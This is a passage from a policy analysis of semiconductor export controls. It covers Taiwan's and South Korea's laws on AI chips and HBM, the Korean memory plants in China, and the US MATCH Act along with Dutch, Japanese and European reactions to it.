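Taiwan could add most to the US rules by checking who owns Taiwanese companies, because a Chinese company can get round those rules for a time by hiding behind one. Taiwan is better placed than BIS to do this, since mainland investors need its government's approval to buy into Taiwanese companies. The ministry could compare the names in the foundries' reports with its investment records and with tax and company registers.

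The legislators' bill would do less than this. It provides for a published list of organisations that China controls or that evade the rules for its benefit. Such a list helps against companies the government has already identified, but not against new front companies. A general test of headquarters and ultimate parent, like the American one, would also cover owners not yet listed.

The Foreign Trade Act also does not cover sales within Taiwan. If TSMC delivers dies to a design company in Hsinchu, the Act does not apply until somebody exports the chips, whereas the US rules cover the delivery itself. Taiwan would need new legislation to control sales between two Taiwanese companies, which is a large step for a trade law. The quarterly report would be a reasonable substitute, since it would at least show the ministry where the dies went.

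#### Dies packaged abroad

Suppose TSMC sends AI dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia, which then ships the finished chips to Shenzhen. Once AI chips are on the list, TSMC will need a permit for the first shipment and a written assurance of end use from the foreign importer or end user. Exporters must keep their records for five years, so investigators would have documents to follow.

But Malaysia is not a restricted region. Shipping there without a permit would bring an administrative penalty, and it is unclear whether current law would make the second shipment a crime. The bill would settle this by punishing anyone who gets the goods to China through a third country. The ministry has promised measures against this diversion without saying whether they would include a criminal offence. Even then, Taiwan could rarely prosecute a packaging manager in Penang, and it has few formal extradition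 arrangements.

#### Technology and software

A foundry also supplies knowledge. Before a designer can lay out a chip, TSMC gives it a design kit, a set of files describing what the process can make. The Foreign Trade Act covers goods and the intellectual property attached to them, and Lin told the hearing that the government may be exceeding its authority by controlling software through its lists. The trade agreement requires Taiwan to control such transfers, so the legislature will probably have to amend the law even if the ministry adds the chips by notice.

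### Could prosecutors use it?

The first change prosecutors need is for the ministry to list AI chips and declare China a restricted region for them, as it already does for chipmaking machines. Five-year sentences would then apply without a new statute.

Fines are a weaker deterrent. The current maximum, about $95,000, is roughly 0.02% of the estimated $500 million that Huawei's dies cost, and the bill would raise it to about $320,000, or 0.06%. Lin proposed tying the fine to the value of the goods, as US law does, and cited the US indictment over $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers as an example. The bill's requirement that courts confiscate illegal gains would matter more than its higher fine.

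Several lawyers at the hearing worried about honest exporters, according to 聯合新聞網. Tseng Hao-wei and Kuan Yu-cheng argued that the law should distinguish companies that know about a diversion from those deceived by a customer. Kuan added that small Taiwanese firms cannot trace where a buyer's customers send the goods. Cheng Yu-fan said that one blocked shipment of $2 million to $3 million could threaten a company's survival, so exporters need a way to appeal.

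Taiwan's Criminal Code already answers part of the first objection, because it punishes negligence only where a statute provides for it. A deceived TSMC manager would therefore not go to prison under Article 27. But negligence is enough for administrative penalties, and a suspension could seriously harm a small exporter. The ministry could reduce that risk by publishing the checks it expects, as BIS does with its red flags, and by not penalising companies that carry them out.

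The industry's position is harder to judge. TSMC sent three representatives to the hearing, but none spoke. Chung, who chaired it, apologised because companies in the Hsinchu science park had received the notice too late to send their views.

### The argument in Taiwan

Supporters of the change first argue that Taiwanese chips in Chinese weapons endanger Taiwan more directly than the United States, because China claims Taiwan and threatens to take it by force. The ministry said that people had taken ordinary commercial chips out of products, or modified them, for use in drones and missiles. Wang Guo-chen, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, told the hearing that China was about a year behind in computing power because its chips were five to ten years behind. He offered this as a reason to keep the controls, but it could equally suggest that China has made up for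 most of its disadvantage in chips.

The lower tariff is a more measurable benefit. A rate of 15% instead of 20% saves $50 million on every $1 billion of Taiwanese goods subject to it. The agreement also exempts 2,072 categories of products, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Either side can leave the agreement on six months' notice, so a Taiwanese government that ignored its export-control promises would risk losing these benefits.

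For foundries, the direct cost of a matching law looks small, because it would mostly cover orders that already need a US licence. In early 2025 the Global Taiwan Institute found that following US controls had cost Taiwanese companies little, because TSMC could sell its capacity to others. Server makers have more to lose, since they handle finished AI systems and deal with many more intermediaries. The cost to foundries would grow if Washington licensed Chinese phone processors while Taiwan continued to delay them, or if the legislators' terms "key materials" and "parts" covered more than the US list.

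Beijing's response is harder to predict. After Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling" to the United States, but no major economic retaliation against Taiwan's chip companies followed. Wang argued that Taiwan need not fear Chinese pressure, because Beijing's earlier bans had done limited damage. But he warned Taiwanese companies about Chinese security reviews and blocking orders, which can forbid firms in China from complying with foreign restrictions. TSMC's Nanjing factory would be exposed to both. The Diplomat called a Chinese complaint at the World Trade Organization possible but unlikely.

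A Taiwanese law would also change who is blamed for violations. The Diplomat noted that TSMC's earlier failures were a matter between a company and American regulators. If Taiwan had its own offence, another case like Sophgo's would also be a failure of Taiwanese enforcement, and Washington could raise it in trade talks. That would give the ministry a reason to look for such cases itself, rather than rely on outside findings such as a Canadian laboratory's teardown of a chip.

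The strongest objection to copying the US rules word for word is that Taiwan's law would then depend on American decisions. BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule within months and suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies within weeks. If Taiwan had put either rule into its own law, its companies could have faced prosecution at home for sales that Washington no longer restricted. Taiwan has also been uncomfortable with restricting exports. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office, and reversed the decision two days later.

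Taiwan has a case for its own controls apart from following Washington. The United States has approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China and could relax the foundry rules in a future deal with Beijing. Without its own list, Taiwan would have no legal basis for stopping TSMC from making AI chips for unlisted Chinese companies. A notice under Article 13 would give the ministry that power, and the ministry could normally follow American licences while keeping the right to refuse. But Taipei might rarely refuse a sale that Washington had approved, because it depends heavily on the United States for arms and trade.

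## What would South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have to do?

South Korea is as important to memory controls as Taiwan is to foundry controls. Korean companies held about 90% of the HBM market when the United States began to control it in December 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Strengthens Semiconductor Export Controls to China Including HBM*, and Samsung also runs a foundry with Chinese customers. Japanese and Dutch companies sell the machines that SMIC and CXMT need to make substitutes for foreign chips and memory. South Korea would therefore have to control exports of the chips its companies make, while Japan and the Netherlands would mostly have to stop their toolmakers from supplying Chinese factories.

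### What Korean law covers

Under South Korea's Foreign Trade Act, exporters need a licence for "strategic items", which are weapons and civilian goods with military uses. The law firm Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) explained that they also need one for unlisted goods that a buyer might use for weapons of mass destruction. The trade ministry keeps the list in a public notice, and Chambers' legal guide *Sanctions 2025* (2025) described it as generally aligned with the international export control agreements. A separate approval regime, which the law firm Yulchon (2026) mentioned, protects sensitive technology. It can stop a company from handing over the know-how for making DRAM, but not from selling the chips.

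The Korean list already includes AI chips. Until this year it covered a chip only if it reached a TPP of 6,000 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. In July 2026 the ministry proposed dropping the link-speed condition from 1 September, according to another law firm's summary, BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). BIS dropped its own link-speed test in 2023.

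The Korean threshold is still higher than the American one of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 ≈ 5,000 TPP

A chip like that needs a US licence for China but would not need a Korean one.

Korean law itself doesn't seem to restrict sales of HBM or ordinary DRAM to China, unless the exporter has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. None of the changes BKL described concerns either kind of memory. In December 2024 a ministry official treated the new HBM control as an American rule for Korean companies to comply with, and said they could limit the impact by switching to permitted ways of exporting, Asia Business Daily reported. Four days after Washington announced that control, the ministry proposed export licences for 21 more technologies. The examples in Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and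 items including quantum computers* were quantum computers and 3D printing. The weapons provision isn't aimed at China either. A revised ministry form for goods covered by it lists five destinations for exporters to choose from: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus.

### Samsung's Chinese chip designers

Samsung's foundry customers include Kunlun, Baidu's chip unit. Samsung made the first Kunlun chip on a 14-nanometre process and packaged it with HBM2. The chip performed up to 260 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 2,080. Samsung would need an American licence to make the same chip for Baidu today, because the designer is Chinese and the foundry presumption covers the process, but it would not need a Korean licence.

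| Samsung's sale to an unlisted Chinese company | Korean licence, under the 2026 proposal | US licence |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 for laptops | No | Normally no |
| HBM3E | Apparently not | Yes, normally refused |
| 14-nanometre chip with a TPP of 2,080 | No | Yes, since November 2026 |
| 7-nanometre AI chip with a TPP of 5,500 | No | Yes, normally refused |
| 7-nanometre AI chip with a TPP of 7,000 | Yes | Yes, normally refused |

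The July proposal also requires exporters to verify the buyer, the recipient and the end user before they apply for a licence. If doubts arise later, even after the sale, they must stop exporting to that party and consult the authorities. BKL expected this to change little in practice, because exporters already had to sign an undertaking with the same content.

These duties would have done little to stop an order like Sophgo's. They apply only to strategic items, so a designer who tells Samsung that a die has a TPP of 4,000 avoids them. To match the American foundry rules, South Korea would need a test based on something Samsung can measure, such as the process node, and a check on who owns the designer.

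Adding HBM to the list would be easier. The ministry could copy the US bandwidth-density threshold into its notice, as it has done with performance figures for AI chips, and it would have only two domestic manufacturers to supervise. Korean customs officers and prosecutors could then pursue the distributors who resell HBM, which BIS now has to do from Washington. But Seoul has a reason to hold back because, as CSIS noted, Beijing is less likely to punish South Korea for a control that Washington imposes.

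### What the Korean companies have at stake

SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in Dalian. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. Bernstein estimates that SK Hynix made 35% of its DRAM in China in 2025. *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (Koh, 2026), written for the regional economic monitor AMRO, similarly estimates that each company's Chinese plants account for 30% to 40% of its global output.

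Samsung and SK Hynix sell more in China than their plants there produce, because they also ship memory from South Korea. Revenue at Samsung's chip sales unit in Shanghai rose from 15.6 trillion to 30.1 trillion won (about $21 billion) in 2024, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports*. SK Hynix's sales were over 13 trillion won (about $9 billion).

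HBM stockpiling explains only part of Samsung's jump. If Samsung had sold all of SemiAnalysis's figure of 11.4 million stacks that year, at 16 gigabytes each and the $15 a gigabyte that Epoch AI assumed for newer memory, they would have brought in about $2.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the increase. Most of the business that a control on ordinary DRAM would threaten is therefore separate from the HBM trade that Washington has already restricted.

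### From a standing permission to yearly licences

Until the end of 2025, American suppliers could send chipmaking tools to the Korean plants in China without applying for individual licences. The Commerce Department called this permission a "Biden-era loophole" when revoking it. The department said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but did not expect to approve equipment to expand or upgrade them. In December 2025 it issued a 2026 licence for Dalian that limited the quantity of equipment, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

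In early November 2026 the department and SK Hynix were still negotiating the 2027 licence for maintaining its Dalian factory, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times (*SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, 2026). A factory needs spare parts all year, so a late licence can be nearly as disruptive as a refusal.

SK Hynix also wants more tools for a production hall in Dalian that it built in 2023 and has only partly equipped. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in New York State and says it needs the income from Dalian to help pay for them. Solidigm's executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since August, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has refused to allow more American tools for upgrades or new capacity. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that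 the plan would need "a green light from the White House".

Washington has more leverage over the expansion of Korean-owned chip plants in China than over their maintenance. These plants produced about 10% of the world's DRAM in 2025, nearly all of it at Wuxi, and stopping that supply during a shortage would hurt American computer makers as well as SK Hynix. Leaving the new hall in Dalian unfinished would hurt them much less. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argued more broadly that Washington depends on Korean cooperation.

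It is unclear how strictly Commerce applies its policy against upgrades. Samsung is converting Xi'an from NAND with about 200 layers to a 286-layer type, with a target of 40,000 wafers a month by December 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Samsung said the work complied with US rules and added no capacity, but Reuters could not determine how many of the necessary licences Washington had granted. YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market reached 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026. If the limits make the Korean plants less competitive, YMTC gains customers, although the policy is meant to restrict its growth.

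### The exemption for Japanese and Dutch machines

BIS's December 2024 rules extended US jurisdiction to many foreign chipmaking tools made with American technology or containing chips made with it. BIS exempted tools shipped from about thirty countries, reasoning that those governments had adequate controls of their own. Japan and the Netherlands gained most, because Tokyo Electron and ASML are the largest toolmakers outside the United States. Tools shipped from South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. The Korean ministry expected little harm, since only a few Korean companies made the affected tools.

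The Netherlands and Japan, the two exempted countries, had restricted exports after negotiating with Washington. The Dutch have kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 they added the most capable of its older deep ultraviolet machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of tool in July 2023. South Korea's July 2026 proposal includes several tools that closely resemble those on Japan's list, such as machines for atomic layer deposition and for cobalt and ruthenium films. If Seoul adopts the proposal, it will have a stronger case for an exemption.

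The exemption covers some machines that the exempted countries don't control themselves, such as Tokyo Electron's tools for etching through-silicon vias. CXMT therefore still gets these machines, and American suppliers lose the sales.

AI Frontiers reported that Japanese lobbying for Tokyo Electron also helped keep CXMT off the Entity List in 2024. If BIS had listed CXMT, the exemption might not have protected Tokyo Electron's sales, because a listing can restrict the American parts in Japanese machines, and Washington would probably have pressed Japan to impose its own restrictions. Tokyo Electron's dependence on Chinese buyers gave the Japanese government a strong reason to intervene, and the government will have the same reason whenever Washington negotiates over memory equipment.

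### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would end this arrangement for allies that don't adopt matching controls by a deadline. They would have to do three things:

- stop nearly all sales to China of the most important chipmaking machines, including every immersion lithography machine and the tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias;
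- require a licence, normally refused, to send almost anything to listed Chinese chip factories;
- require a licence to service equipment in those factories.

The U.S. Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, introduced in April 2026, names CXMT, SMIC, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong as companies that warrant comprehensive controls. The bill would affect foundry services and DRAM only indirectly, by restricting the machines that SMIC and CXMT need to replace foreign supply. In effect, it would impose on CXMT's suppliers, including the Japanese ones, controls that BIS decided against in 2024.

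The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). That text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the machines and factories within | 60 days | 90 days |
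| Allies must match US controls within | 150 days | 240 days |
| One extension of up to | 90 days | 60 days |
| The law expires after | No expiry date | Five years |

Under the Senate bill, officials must certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would harm US security before they impose controls on an ally. The House version does not require this. If officials cannot certify that every ally has complied, the commerce secretary must act, and an extension cannot be used to accept weaker allied rules.

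The American controls would then cover any machine that has any American content or contains a chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment. In practice, that is every modern chipmaking machine. US officials could lift the controls for an ally that later complied.

The Senate bill would partly protect Korean plants in China. It excludes exports to existing factories that foreign companies own and run, which should cover the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. But the bill defines the controls to include servicing, while the exclusion mentions only exports. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) therefore found it unclear whether repairs, calibration and software updates would qualify.

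Under another clause in the Senate text, a factory counts as restricted if its owner has a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Samsung or SK Hynix might want such an agreement in case they lose access to American tools. A literal reading would then put their Chinese plants in the same category as SMIC's.

The bill is close to becoming law. In early December, Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML and others would need US permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The final text was due within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

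Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House version. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 28 August 2027, or 27 October with a 60-day extension.

### Negotiation or compulsion?

The two routes are more similar than the debate over them implies. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", and the December 2024 exemptions rewarded countries that had already imposed controls. The dispute is over who decides whether an ally has done enough and what happens if it hasn't.

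#### Speed

Negotiation was slow. Washington imposed its first broad equipment controls in October 2022, but the Dutch licensing rules for deep ultraviolet machines took effect only in September 2023. Two more ASML models came under Dutch licensing in September 2024, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter that opposes the bill. Chinese buyers used the time to buy more equipment, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

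FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, described the bill as closing the gap between American and allied controls by giving allied governments a limited time to match. But a deadline also gives buyers advance notice. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, Chinese factories could receive about 60 more in 240 days. The real number would probably be lower, since China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen to about 19%. Neither version of the bill requires allies to freeze shipments before the deadline.

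The United States can control foundry services and HBM without action by its allies, because the foreign direct product rule already covers both. Matching South Korean laws would improve enforcement of a control that already works through Samsung and SK Hynix.

#### Evasion

According to Amuse on X, an ASML machine destined for China during Trump's first term contained too little American content for Washington to block it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister instead, the export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine. Under the MATCH Act, Washington could block the same machine directly.

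It would still need ASML to comply. ASML has strong reasons to, because it builds the light sources for its deep ultraviolet machines in California, and the House text lists light sources among the components that officials should consider controlling. Tokyo Electron would be harder to pressure this way if its machines depend less on any one American part.

National controls catch more small evaders than the American rule. Dutch and Japanese customs officers can inspect a shipment and demand a licence, and prosecutors there can charge a dealer who has no American business to lose. Under the American rule, BIS would have to learn of the shipment some other way. But national controls have gaps wherever a government leaves a product out, as with the exemption for through-silicon via tools.

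Restricting servicing could help China get around the controls. A lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that if ASML could no longer maintain its machines in China, a Chinese lithography company might hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. The change from a ban to a licence requirement reduces that risk, provided Washington grants some licences.

#### Resentment

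The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, citing Politico). Germany also has its own interest in the matter, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

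Šefčovič also claimed that there was "no leakage" from European controls. That is true only in the sense that ASML follows Dutch law. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on deep ultraviolet machines that ASML sold it legally, and the bill's supporters object to such sales.

Resentment could reduce cooperation in practice. In late November the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing, where a joint declaration reaffirmed consultations on export controls. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, quoted the French trade minister as saying that "all European Union instruments remain available". These include the EU's anti-coercion law, which allows trade restrictions in response to economic pressure. If European governments went further and forbade ASML to comply with US controls, the company would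 have to break either American or European law.

Washington's own policy toward China makes it harder to persuade allies to tighten their controls. The Dutch government would be asking ASML to give up perhaps a fifth of its revenue while the United States has approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. Trump also suspended the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies during trade talks with Beijing, so an ally that tightened its law could end up enforcing a control that Washington had given up in negotiations.

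Korean reactions are more mixed. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reported that the bill would burden the Korean plants in China but could help Samsung and SK Hynix keep their lead by slowing CXMT and YMTC. South Korea has no company in ASML's position, so it could accept equipment controls more easily than the Netherlands if Washington guaranteed maintenance of the three plants.

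#### A bargain for each country

Washington could therefore offer Seoul maintenance licences lasting several years, in place of the yearly ones, in return for Seoul adding HBM to its control list and providing regular reports on Samsung's orders from new chip designers. This would give SK Hynix certainty about its Wuxi plant, and Washington would get Korean enforcement without asking for a ban on ordinary DRAM.

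Japan's most useful change would be to require licences for through-silicon via tools and for equipment going to CXMT's advanced lines. The Japanese ministry could add the tools by ordinance, as it did in 2023. BIS could set a short deadline and, if Tokyo did not act, withdraw the exemption for those tools alone. This would still compel Japan, but only over a few products that matter directly to HBM, and Tokyo Electron could keep selling equipment for older chips.

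The Dutch case is the hardest, because nearly everything Washington wants would come from one company, ASML. A ban on all immersion machines would also restrict factories that make ordinary 28-nanometre chips, of which China produces about two-thirds of the world's supply. Requiring licences to service SMIC's advanced lines would be a narrower measure, affecting machines already in use. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has taken the matter directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He also plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but Congress may have settled the bill's text by then.
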